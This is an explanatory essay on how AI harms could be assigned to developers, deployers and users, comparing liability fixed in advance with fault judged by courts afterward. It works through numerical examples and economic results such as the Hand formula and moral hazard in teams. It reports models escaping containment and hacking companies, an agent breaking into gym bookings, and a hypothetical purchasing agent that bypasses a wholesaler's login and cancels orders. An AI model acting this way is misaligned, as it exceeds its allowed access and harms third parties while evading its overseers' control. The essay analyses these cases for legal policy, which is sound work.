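# Fault Assigned in Advance or Judged Afterward, and Investment in AI Safety

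## What is the difference between assigning fault in advance and judging it afterward?

Liability law determines who bears the cost when one party harms another. Much of it is tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation. State judges in the United States developed most of its principles case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). This law is hard to apply to AI systems because several parties influence what one system does. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product, and a user gives the product its task. The system may then do something none of them asked for. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment and hacked other companies, and Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer in the law. Stanford Law School's *From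 Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that the software itself cannot owe anything because it is not a legal entity.

There are two broad ways to decide who pays for a harm. A legislature or the parties to a contract can name the payer before any harm happens. Otherwise, a court decides afterward who was at fault and divides the loss. Lawyers call these methods "ex ante" and "ex post", though they also use the terms for other distinctions.

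### One incident under both methods

In an invented example, a hotel chain needs 10,000 roses by Friday and gives the job to an AI purchasing agent. A software firm sells the agent, which runs on an AI lab's model. The agent finds a flower wholesaler that has never dealt with the hotel and whose stock other buyers have already reserved. It gets past the login of the wholesaler's ordering system and cancels the reservations. The wholesaler shuts the system down for three days to repair it and loses $100,000 in sales. The lab is the developer, the software firm is the deployer, the hotel is the user and the wholesaler is the third party.

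Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a milder case that has allegedly happened already. An Australian asked an AI agent to get them a place in a full fitness class, and the agent is said to have broken into the gym's bookings and taken a stranger's spot.

Suppose a statute already required the deployer, here the software firm, to pay for any break-in by its agents. The lawsuit would be short, because the wholesaler would only have to prove that the agent broke in and that the break-in cost $100,000. The software firm would then owe that amount, however well it had tested its agent. The lab and the hotel would owe the wholesaler nothing, though the software firm might be able to reclaim part of the money from the lab under a contract.

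Without such a statute, the wholesaler sues all three and a jury hears what each of them did. Suppose the evidence shows that the lab had seen the model bypass logins in testing, the software firm had put no block on such behavior, and the hotel had clicked through a warning. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the lab, 30% on the software firm and 20% on the hotel, so they owe $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. A different jury might have put 70% on the software firm. The three firms had no formula for predicting the division. Edelman (2007) observes that dividing damages by fault is now the dominant method in tort cases, but that how to apportion the fault remains uncertain.

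### The doctrines a court would use

Negligence is liability for taking less care than the law requires. The wholesaler would have to show that a defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused the loss. The loss must also have been foreseeable, which Abungu (2026) calls a vexing question when an autonomous agent does the harm directly. The lab could argue that nobody would expect an order for roses to lead to a break-in. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) discuss a similar case in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They think it plausible that existing law would hold the developer liable if the developer had failed to guard against such behavior.

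Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm must pay for it, however careful they were. The software firm's tests and safeguards would therefore not affect the verdict. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

Product liability requires the commercial seller of a defective product to pay for injuries that the defect causes, without proof of carelessness. The wholesaler would first need to prove that the purchasing agent was a "product", and then that it was defective when the firm sold it. As of 2024 there was little case law on software, and van der Merwe and colleagues reported that software usually did not count as a product unless it formed part of a physical one.

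Comparative fault divides the loss in proportion to blame, and the victim can bear a share too. If the wholesaler had never changed its factory-set password and the jury assigned it 10% of the fault, it would recover $90,000.

Under joint and several liability, which applies in some states, the victim can collect the whole award from any one liable defendant (IRMI, *Joint and several liability*). If the software firm has gone bankrupt, the wholesaler can collect the full $100,000 from the lab, which may then recover only the hotel's $20,000. But the rule covers only defendants found liable. The Law Commission of Ontario stresses that a plaintiff must prove its case against each defendant before the court apportions any fault.

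The hotel can also argue that it isn't responsible for what the agent did outside its task. An employer is responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, but ordinarily not for what they do outside it. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this idea to agents that drift from their task, and proposes using the log of exchanges between user and agent as the main evidence of where the drift began. If the log contained only a request for roses, it would help the hotel's case and direct attention to the two firms that built the agent.

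There is also a real chance that the case would never reach a jury. The wholesaler lost only money, and courts have generally been reluctant to allow negligence claims for such "pure economic loss". *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) gives the example of a restaurant that loses trade because a trucker has destroyed the bridge leading to it. The restaurant generally cannot recover from the trucker. Farnsworth considers a blanket rule against such claims too broad, and attributes the justified refusals to two concerns, respect for contracts and fear of unlimited liability. Neither concern applies very well to the wholesaler, which had no contract with the three firms and lost a single definite sum. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model behaves much like a serious human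 wrongdoer, and breaking into a computer system seems a good candidate. Until courts do so, the wholesaler may bear the whole $100,000 loss if fault is judged afterward, whereas a statute could cover lost sales from the start.

### Three meanings of "in advance"

The phrase "in advance" can refer to when the responsible party becomes known, when the required level of care becomes known, or when someone pays. These can happen at different times.

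A statute that names the deployer settles in advance who is responsible, and a contract can do the same. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes terms under which the software company Docker requires its customers to defend it against third-party claims arising from what an AI agent does. Such terms bind only those who accept them, so the wholesaler, who signed nothing, could still sue Docker. The contract would then determine whether Docker or its customer pays.

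The required level of care is a separate matter. A legislature could write that an agent must stop at any login for which it holds no credentials, or that deployers must take reasonable care, leaving judges to decide later what that meant. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats this as a choice about when to decide what a law requires. Detailed rules usually cost more to write, while open standards cost more to interpret, both for firms deciding how to act and for courts looking back. Kaplow argues that when firms can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose meaning is settled only after they have acted. Enforcement also differs. Regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed, as Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*,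 while a negligence suit can be brought only after an injury.

The state can make a party pay for a risky act itself or only if the act causes harm. The difference matters when the party has few assets. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an act that is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The threat of having to pay after the harm deters only someone with assets of at least 500, while a certain penalty of 100 for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50.

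Existing and proposed arrangements combine the three dates in different ways.

| Arrangement | Responsible party | Required care | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Known after the harm | Often known only after the harm | After the harm, to the victim |
| Strict liability for a named party | Known before | No set level | After the harm, to the victim |
| Safety regulation with fines | Known before, for fines only | Known before | On violation, to the state |
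| Tax on expected harm | Known before | No set level | Before the harm, to the state |
| Immunity for firms that meet set conditions | Known before: not the firm that complies | Known before | None from the complying firm |

Under safety regulation, an inspector may fine the software firm for a missing safeguard, but the wholesaler may still have nobody to compensate it. The tax comes from *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), which notes that it also leaves victims without compensation. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) uses "carrot" for conditional immunity, which gives firms protection from lawsuits in return for measures such as outside audits.

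Lawmakers can use several of these at once. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a rule written before any harm occurs can determine the outcome of a later lawsuit. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) presents a model in which using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risks, and those who cause harm may escape suit or be unable to pay.

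The table also shows how the usual terms can mislead. Shavell classes all of tort law as intervention after harm, and Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, likewise calls liability "ex post" and regulation "ex ante". These labels correctly describe when payment happens, even under strict liability. But a firm setting its testing budget wants to know whether it would be the one to pay for harm, and under strict liability for a named deployer, it knows that before it ships anything. Strict liability is less clear beforehand when it depends on whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous", because a judge would decide after the harm whether releasing a powerful model qualifies.

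### What counts as safety investment

A developer's safety investment includes research on alignment (making a model pursue the goals its makers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). It also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming (trying to make the model misbehave) and safeguards against misuse. A deployer spends more on safeguards for the particular task. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, recommends consent steps, compliance logs, guardrails and access controls, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes prompts that make the user authorize each purchase. The user's precautions are mostly smaller. The hotel, for example, could have set a spending limit, restricted the agent to approved suppliers and read the warning.

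Some spending prompted by liability, such as spending on lawyers and disclaimers, does not belong on this list because it changes who pays for harm without reducing the harm. Ramakrishnan warns, as do van der Merwe and colleagues, that fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models, because the findings could later help a plaintiff. Delaying a release or selling fewer agents does reduce harm, but it does so by lowering the firm's activity level, meaning how much of a risky thing it does, and may add nothing to the safety budget.

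### Customers and strangers

Firms have some reason to invest in safety even where nobody can sue them, and the strength of that reason depends on who gets hurt. Suppose an agent subscription costs $100 to provide and exposes each customer to an average of $10 in losses, and $3 of extra testing would cut those losses to $2. Customers who can see the difference will prefer to pay $103 and lose $2 rather than pay $100 and lose $10, so the firm tests even though no law requires it. In Shavell's market model, firms take the right amount of care without any liability when customers can observe each product's risk. If customers know only the average risk across all products, a firm that tests cannot charge more for it, so without liability no firm tests.

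Now suppose the same $10 loss falls on strangers such as the wholesaler. Even a perfectly informed hotel compares $100 with $103 and buys the cheaper agent. The testing would still save more than it costs, but the savings would go to people who are not buying the agent. Weil therefore predicts systematic underinvestment in protecting third parties. The wholesaler could in principle pay the software firm to add a safeguard, but it did not know in advance which agent would use its ordering system.

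Pressure from customers can be weak too. Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that consumers have little financial reason to demand safer AI products, because they misjudge the risks and their health and disability insurers do not adjust premiums for the AI products they use. However, unlike the wholesaler, who has no subscription, a customer can cancel after a bad experience.

### The question, and what it leaves out

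The two methods may differ in deterrence, meaning how much they lead developers, deployers and users to spend on making AI systems safe. That spending depends on how each party weighs the cost of precautions against the liability it expects to pay. More spending is not always better, since some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent, and heavy liability can hold back useful products.

Liability law also aims to compensate victims and treat the parties fairly, as well as to deter harm, and a policy can serve one of these aims without serving the others. A public fund that paid the wholesaler $100,000 within a month would compensate it in full, but would give the software firm no more reason to test its agent unless the firm's contributions to the fund rose with the risk it created. A tax on risky agents might persuade the firm to test but leave the wholesaler with nothing. A statute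 that made the software firm pay for a flaw the lab had concealed would strike many people as unfair, though it could still produce safer agents if software firms responded by refusing to buy models that nobody had properly tested.

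## How does having to pay for harm lead one party, or several, to take care?

A firm that may have to pay for harm can spend money now to make the harm less likely. Economists have modeled this choice since the early 1970s, first for one injurer and later for several. The basic model assumes that every party knows the risks, cares only about average costs and can pay whatever it owes.

### One firm that can cause harm

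Let x be the firm's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the size of the harm. The expected harm is then p(x)h. More care lowers the chance of an accident, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the efficient level of care, x*, minimizes this sum.

Suppose only the software firm that sells the purchasing agent can affect the risk of a break-in, and that a break-in would cost the wholesaler $1,000,000, ten times the loss in the earlier example.

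| Spending on care | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | 7% | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| $30,000 | 4.5% | $45,000 | $75,000 |

The efficient level is $20,000. Another $10,000 of testing would prevent only $5,000 of expected harm, so society is better off accepting the remaining 5% risk. If the firm can vary its spending by any amount, x* is the point where −p′(x*)h = 1, which means the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

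Under strict liability, the firm pays for its care and for any harm, so its average cost is the figure in the last column of the table. It spends $20,000 on care because that option has the lowest average cost.

Suppose that under negligence the court requires $20,000 of care. A firm that spends less still bears the whole cost in the last column, while a firm that spends $20,000 or more pays only for its care. The firm's four options now cost it $100,000, $80,000, $20,000 and $30,000, so it again spends $20,000. Brown (1973) first proved, in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, that both rules lead to efficient care. According to Shavell's survey of accident law, the result also holds when care has many components and when it affects the size of the harm as well as its likelihood.

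In this model, strict liability produces no more care than negligence, even though it costs the firm $70,000 on average and negligence costs it only $20,000. Precautions beyond x* cost more than they save, so a firm under strict liability would rather pay for the occasional accident. The $50,000 difference is the remaining expected harm, which the firm bears under strict liability and the wholesaler bears under negligence.

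### The Hand formula

The negligence result requires a court that sets the standard at x*. American judges have a rough method for doing so, which comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with no attendant aboard. Under the Hand formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the accident P times the loss L:

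B < P × L

To reach x*, a court has to apply the formula to one added precaution at a time and count only the risk that precaution would remove. Raising spending from $10,000 to $20,000 costs $10,000 and cuts the chance of a $1,000,000 loss by two percentage points, which reduces expected harm by $20,000, so a firm that omits this step is negligent. Raising spending again to $30,000 costs another $10,000 but reduces expected harm by only $5,000, so the firm may omit it without being negligent. A court that compared the last $10,000 with the whole remaining expected harm of $50,000 would wrongly find the firm negligent, because the extra testing would remove only $5,000 of that harm.

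### How many agents to deploy, and other things courts do not see

The software firm also decides how many hotels to serve. Suppose each new client requires $20,000 of care and still adds $50,000 of expected harm to wholesalers, and one hotel would bring in $40,000 before those costs. Under negligence the firm accepts the hotel, because it will take due care and so won't have to pay for break-ins. It gains $20,000, wholesalers lose $50,000 on average, and society is $30,000 worse off. Under strict liability the firm turns the hotel away or charges it more.

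Let b(z) be the benefit of serving z clients. The number of clients is efficient when the benefit of one more, b′(z), equals x* + p(x*)h. A firm under strict liability stops at that number, but a firm under negligence keeps adding clients until b′(z) falls to x*, so it serves too many. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this with taxis. If careful drivers owe nothing for the pedestrians they hit, fares leave out the cost of those injuries and people take too many rides. Making drivers pay damages for every injury raises fares and reduces the number of rides.

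A court could in principle treat excessive activity as negligent, but it would have to work out how many rides, or how many purchasing agents, are too many. The same difficulty affects any kind of care that leaves no evidence. Shavell's survey gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Because a court cannot observe this, it cannot require it, so drivers check less often under negligence than under strict liability, which leads them to check as often as is worthwhile. An AI lab's safety work probably has many such components, such as how closely engineers read the transcripts of a test or how hard they look for an explanation when a model behaves oddly.

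Restraining activity is not always beneficial. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) argue in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that where ordinary precautions already remove most of the harm, strict liability adds little and may suppress valuable uses. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that agents can benefit people who pay nothing for them. A firm that pays for all the harm its agents cause but collects only part of their benefit will deploy too few of them.

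Victims can take care too. A wholesaler that always receives full compensation has no financial reason to replace its factory-set password. The usual remedy is a defense of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. With that defense, strict liability again leads both sides to take efficient care, provided the court sets the victim's standard of care correctly. But Shavell proved in the 1980 article that no liability rule based on the two sides' care can also lead both to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss, and the rule can only divide that loss between them.

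### Three parties and one loss

A similar difficulty arises when several parties cause harm together. Jacob and Lovat (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, describe a gas power plant whose safety depends on how often the operator checks the pressure and how reliable the supplier's turbine is. To take efficient care, each firm must consider all the harm its own carelessness would add. But the firms together owe the victims a single sum, which they must divide.

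The choice of rule can matter a lot, as the example of the purchasing agent shows. Suppose a break-in would again cost the wholesaler $1,000,000 and has a 10% chance of happening if nobody takes care. The lab (the developer), the software firm (the deployer) and the hotel (the user) can each take one precaution, and their effects are additive.

| Party | Cost of its care | Reduction in the chance of harm | Expected harm prevented |
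|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $30,000 | 5 points | $50,000 |
| Deployer | $15,000 | 2 points | $20,000 |
| User | $5,000 | 1 point | $10,000 |

Each precaution prevents more harm than it costs, so all three parties should take care. Together they would spend $50,000 and leave a 2% risk of harm, an expected loss of $20,000, for a total cost of $70,000. Whether they do depends on the liability rule.

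| Rule | Who takes care | Spending on care | Remaining expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares fixed in advance at 50/30/20 | Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Whole loss on the user | User | $5,000 | $90,000 | $95,000 |
| Whole loss on the deployer | Deployer | $15,000 | $80,000 | $95,000 |
| Whole loss on the developer | Developer | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Accurate judgment afterward, with negligent parties paying the whole loss | All three | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
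| Full loss charged to each party | All three | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |

With fixed shares, the developer would spend $30,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm, but it would save only $25,000 because it pays half. The deployer would spend $15,000 to save $6,000, and the user would spend $5,000 to save $2,000. All three therefore prefer to do nothing, even though each is certain to pay a share if a break-in happens.

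Different percentages would not help much. The developer takes care only if its share of the loss is at least 60%, the deployer only if its share is at least 75%, and the user only if its share is at least 50%. Any two of these add up to more than 100%, so no division of the loss can lead more than one party to take care. A legislature that fixes shares does best by giving the developer at least 60%, which makes the total cost $80,000. These figures are invented. If precautions cost much less than the harm they prevent, fixed shares could lead all three parties to take them. For example, a party with a 20% share takes any precaution that saves more than five times its cost.

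### Why dividing the loss weakens everyone's incentive

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies the same problem among people who work together. Suppose an employer can see a team's total output but not who worked hard, and the members divide all of it among themselves. A member who slacks off gets the full benefit of working less but shares the loss in output with the whole team, so everyone works too little.

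Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Let sᵢ(y) be member i's pay when output is y. A member makes the efficient effort only if each extra dollar of output raises that member's own pay by a dollar, so sᵢ′ must equal 1 for every member. But the payments must add up to output, so the sᵢ′ must add up to 1. These conditions cannot both hold when there are two or more members. This proof covers only pay schemes that change smoothly with output, but Border also gives a longer one for every scheme in which the members share out exactly what they produce.

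The same argument applies to harm, with the signs reversed. For three parties to take efficient care, each must lose a dollar for every dollar of expected harm it fails to prevent. That requires three dollars of liability for each dollar of harm, but shares fixed in advance always add up to one dollar.

A legislature could accept this and charge each party the full loss. The developer would then spend $30,000 to save itself $50,000, the deployer $15,000 to save $20,000, and the user $5,000 to save $10,000. After a $1,000,000 break-in, however, the three would pay $3,000,000. If the wholesaler received all of it, it would gain $2,000,000 from the break-in and have little reason to lock its systems. The state could keep the extra $2,000,000 as a fine, but the three firms would still face an average cost of $110,000 ($50,000 for care and $60,000 in payments) for an agent that costs society only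 $70,000, and they might abandon a useful product. If they acted together, they might also overspend on care, because a further precaution that cost $25,000 and prevented $10,000 of harm would save them $30,000 in payments.

Holmstrom's own solution also leaves the sums unbalanced. In Border's version, each member receives an agreed payment if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short, so after a failure nobody on the team gets the money. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that the sums can sometimes balance if the members dislike risk. The contract that achieves this, which Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, punishes all members but one after a bad result. A legislature seems unlikely to adopt the equivalent for AI firms.

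Dividing strict liability according to each party's contribution does not solve the problem either. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) models two firms that dump waste in one landfill, where each additional ton does more damage than the last. If each firm pays in proportion to what it dumped, a firm that dumps more raises both its own bill and the other firm's. It ignores the increase in the other firm's bill and dumps too much. Charging each firm for the damage its own waste adds would correct this, but would again collect more than the total damage.

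### Why accurate judgment afterward avoids the problem

Holmstrom's result holds only if nobody knows who failed to take care. A court that can see who took care can base payment on that, so each party can face a penalty for carelessness much larger than any share of the loss.

Suppose the lab and the hotel have taken care. The software firm can spend $15,000 on care and owe nothing. If it doesn't, it will be the only negligent party, the chance of a break-in will be 4%, and it will owe $40,000 on average, so it takes care. The lab likewise compares $30,000 for care with $70,000 in expected liability, and the hotel compares $5,000 with $30,000. Each party faces the full loss, as it would if the law charged everyone the full amount, but nobody pays it because everyone takes care.

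The three parties might instead all be careless, each hoping to pay only a fraction of the damages. Together they would owe $100,000 on average, while care would cost them $50,000 in total. However the court divided the $100,000, at least one party would owe more than its care would cost, so that party would take care instead. The same is true of any two careless parties. More generally, if the court sets each party's standard at the efficient level, the only stable outcome is that every party meets its standard, whatever formula the court uses to divide damages among the negligent. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) presented this result, and *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) proves it for two injurers.

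In this model, the shares that comparative fault assigns to the lab and the software firm, whether 50/30 or 10/70, have no effect on care, because a party that has met its standard owes nothing. Uncertainty about the percentages matters only if some party expects to be found negligent, which can easily happen when courts make mistakes or firms cannot tell what the standard is.

The rule for what a party owes when it alone is careless has a much larger effect. Suppose a negligent party pays only a set share of the loss (50% for the developer, 30% for the deployer, 20% for the user), and the wholesaler bears the shares of those who took care. If the lab and the hotel are careful, the software firm risks 30% of $40,000, or $12,000, which is less than the $15,000 its safeguard costs. The firm therefore drops the safeguard, and the total cost rises to $75,000. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude more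 generally that, in their negligence model, joint and several liability, under which a negligent firm can owe the entire loss, produces efficient care, while liability for a proportional share produces too little.

The better of the $70,000 and $80,000 results comes from making each party's payment depend on its own care, not from judging fault afterward. In the example, the court knows every party's costs and conduct, while the legislature can only assign percentages. A legislature that knew as much could list the three precautions in a statute and make anyone who omitted one pay for the whole loss, and all three parties would again take care.

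A statute can also combine the two methods by making the developer pay unless the deployer or user was careless. The deployer and user would take care to avoid bearing the loss, and the developer would take care because it expected to pay for any remaining harm. The developer would also have a reason to limit its activity, which it lacks under plain negligence. Herbosch favors a similar rule for deployers who choose to rely on an agent and are harmed themselves. The developer would be strictly liable, but its liability would be reduced according to the deployer's own responsibility.

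### The cheapest cost avoider

If the law names one party, it needs a way to choose which. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the loss should fall on the party who can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, now usually called the cheapest cost avoider or least-cost avoider. In a 2019 report on liability for digital technologies, an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended placing losses on the cheapest cost avoider or on whoever can insure most cheaply.

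As Shavell notes in the survey, the idea assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. Suppose a single block on unauthorized logins would remove the entire risk, and the lab could build it for $20,000 or the software firm for $35,000. Only the lab should build it, since a second block would be wasted. A statute can achieve this immediately by naming the lab. Courts can also achieve it through a solution that Dillbary reports from Landes and Posner, in which the court first holds both parties liable and then lets one recover everything from the other, so that the cheaper avoider bears the whole loss.

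In the three-party example, no party can remove the risk alone, so "cheapest" becomes ambiguous. The hotel's precaution costs the least, both in total and for each percentage point of risk removed ($5,000, against $6,000 for the lab and $7,500 for the software firm). But a legislature that chose the hotel for its low price would be choosing the wrong party, and the total cost would be $95,000. The lab is the best choice because its precaution saves $20,000 after subtracting its cost, compared with $5,000 for each of the others.

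Li and colleagues would make the developer liable for risks that arise from an AI system's design, because the developer has information about the system that outsiders cannot easily obtain or understand. They would generally hold operators liable only for fault, unless the use is extremely dangerous. Their argument is theoretical, and the best party to hold liable could be different when the harm depends mainly on how a deployer connects the model to other systems.

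### Repairing a bad assignment by bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if the parties can bargain freely, they can pay one another to take the precautions worth taking, so it matters less which of them is liable for harm.

Suppose the law makes the lab pay for the whole loss. The software firm's safeguard would save the lab $20,000 and cost the software firm $15,000, so both gain if the lab pays anything between those amounts. The lab might offer a $17,000 discount to software firms that block break-ins. Setting a spending limit and restricting the agent to approved suppliers would cost the hotel $5,000 and save the lab $10,000, so the lab could also pay the hotel $7,000 to do both. All three would then take care, and the total cost would fall from $80,000 to $70,000.

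The same thing could happen if the law made the hotel pay for the harm, since the hotel would be willing to pay the lab up to $50,000 for a precaution that costs $30,000. Even under the 50/30/20 split, the three firms would take every precaution, because together they bear the entire loss and would gain $30,000 by agreeing to do so. The law's choice would still affect who ends up poorer, but it would no longer affect how safe the agent is.

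According to Li and colleagues, Coase's prediction holds only if the parties can bargain without friction and have perfect information about everything that affects the risk. They doubt that these conditions hold for AI, where the firms along a supply chain know different things and many victims have no contract with any of them. Herbosch adds that experiments have not adequately confirmed the prediction, and that the unpredictability of AI systems makes bargaining harder. A lab cannot easily price a safeguard if it does not know what its model might do without one.

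The number of parties also affects whether a lab can negotiate. A lab could negotiate with ten large software firms, but hardly with millions of users, most of whom will accept standard terms or go elsewhere.

Holmstrom's problem can also recur within the contract. If the lab cannot check whether the hotel restricted the agent to approved suppliers, the two can only agree on what share of a loss each pays, and those shares still add up to one. A useful contract has to reward care that the other side can verify, for example through logs showing that a safeguard was on. Such evidence may be easier to get while the firms are working together than years later in court. Bargaining is therefore most likely to work between a lab and a few large deployers that share technical records, and least likely to work with strangers such as the wholesaler.

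### What a court or legislature must know

Negligence requires a court to know far more than strict liability does, especially when several parties could have prevented the harm.

| Rule | What a legislature must know beforehand | What a court must know afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for one named party | Whose care saves the most, across a whole class of cases | Who caused the harm, and how large it was |
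| Shares fixed in advance | Every party's costs and savings, to choose the least harmful split | Who caused the harm, and how large it was |
| Negligence with one injurer | Nothing about particular precautions | The efficient level of care, the care actually taken, the cause and the harm |
| Negligence with several injurers | Nothing about particular precautions | The same for each party, including how their precautions combine |
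| Full loss charged to each party | Which parties to charge | Who caused the harm, and how large it was |

With several injurers, a court cannot judge each one separately. The effects of the three precautions in the example add up, but real precautions often overlap. If the lab has trained its model never to bypass a login, the software firm's block may prevent very little, and omitting it may be reasonable. Otherwise, the block may be essential. The court has to estimate the chance of harm under each combination of precautions, for a system that even its developer may not fully understand.

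Under strict liability, a court need not know what testing costs or what it achieves, because a firm that expects to pay for the harm has good reason to find out. If the firm can raise the victim's or the deployer's carelessness as a defense, the court must still set a standard of care for them. A legislature that writes detailed precautions into a statute needs the same facts as a court applying negligence, and it needs them before any accident has shown how the system fails.

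A legislature that names a single payer needs less information, but it can still name the wrong one. In the example, naming the deployer instead of the developer costs $15,000. If the legislature correctly names the developer, accurate judgment afterward is better by only $10,000. Naming the developer therefore becomes the better rule once legal fees and mistaken verdicts cost society more than $10,000.

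## What errors do courts make when they judge care after an accident?

In the three-party example, judging fault after the accident gave the lowest total cost, but only because the court made no mistakes. Real judges and juries already know that an accident followed when they assess a precaution. In cases about AI systems, they also rely on evidence that mostly belongs to the firms they are judging.

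### Knowing how it turned out

People who know that something happened tend to think it was more likely than they would have thought beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This matters for negligence because the P in the Hand formula is the probability of an accident as a careful person would have seen it before it happened.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* on 76 Stanford undergraduates, who watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to be there through the winter and raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. Two other groups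 heard almost identical evidence at a trial, after learning that the city had not hired an operator and that the river had flooded a bakery in the bridge's first winter. In one of the trials, the judge also warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently.

| Group | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
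|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Trial after the flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Trial after the flood, with the warning | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

Most of the jurors therefore found negligence in a decision that three quarters of the planners would have made, and the warning had almost no effect. The participants were students who decided alone, and nobody told the jurors that the bakery had to prove its case, which may have widened the gap. Kamin and Rachlinski also allow that the planners, rather than the jurors, may have erred by underestimating the danger before the accident, but a city that relied on the planners' judgment would still lose in court.

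Later experiments on negligence mostly agree. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a farmer spends her flood-protection budget on her workers' kitchens. Participants who read that a flood then killed a worker and two children rated her as more negligent than those who read that the river stayed low. Professional judges show the bias too. In an experiment with 84 German judges, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, those who knew of the harm found it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat an influential 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and two failed.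 Hindsight probably affects negligence verdicts, but nobody knows by how much in a real trial with deliberation and opposing experts.

An earlier warning may work better. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, warned half of 132 online participants before they heard anything about the case. On average, they put the likelihood of the injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for the others. But everyone knew the injury had happened, so it is unclear how much of the bias the warning removed. Courts could also have jurors judge the conduct before they hear about the injury, but Conklin reports mixed results for such split trials, perhaps because jurors can guess that somebody got hurt.

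The most effective remedy Kneer and Skoczeń tried was an expert witness who put the chance of a flood at 5%. The outcome then made no significant difference to ratings of negligence. This remedy may be hard to use for AI. A witness in the drawbridge case could draw on 60 years of river levels, while an expert on a model released three months earlier might have little except the developer's tests.

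Reasoning from outcomes can be valid. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats an outcome as possible evidence of how large the risk was and how good the decision was. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. After a flood in the first winter, the juror should consider 15% three times as likely as 5%, which raises the average estimate from 10% to 12.5%. The city did not have this better estimate when it made its decision.

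### When firms cannot predict the standard

Even a court without hindsight bias can lead firms to take too much or too little care if they don't know where it will set the standard. Craswell and Calfee found this in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), after first modeling the problem in a Federal Trade Commission working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

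Suppose a software firm can choose between no care, standard care and extra care, and standard care has the lowest total cost. The last two columns show the firm's own average cost, which is its spending on care plus its expected damages. Each column uses a different set of chances that a court will hold the firm liable if harm occurs.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost if the chances of liability are 100%, 40% and 10% | Firm's cost if the chances are 20%, 15% and 10% |
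|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Standard | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| Extra | $45,000 | $40,000 | $85,000 | $49,000 | $49,000 |

With the first set of chances, the firm takes extra care. Moving from standard to extra care costs $15,000 and prevents only $10,000 of harm, but it cuts the firm's expected damages by $16,000, from $20,000 to $4,000, mostly because the chance of losing in court falls from 40% to 10%. With the second set, the firm takes no care. Standard care would prevent $50,000 of harm for $30,000, but it would save the firm only $12,500 in damages because the firm would probably escape liability even without taking care.

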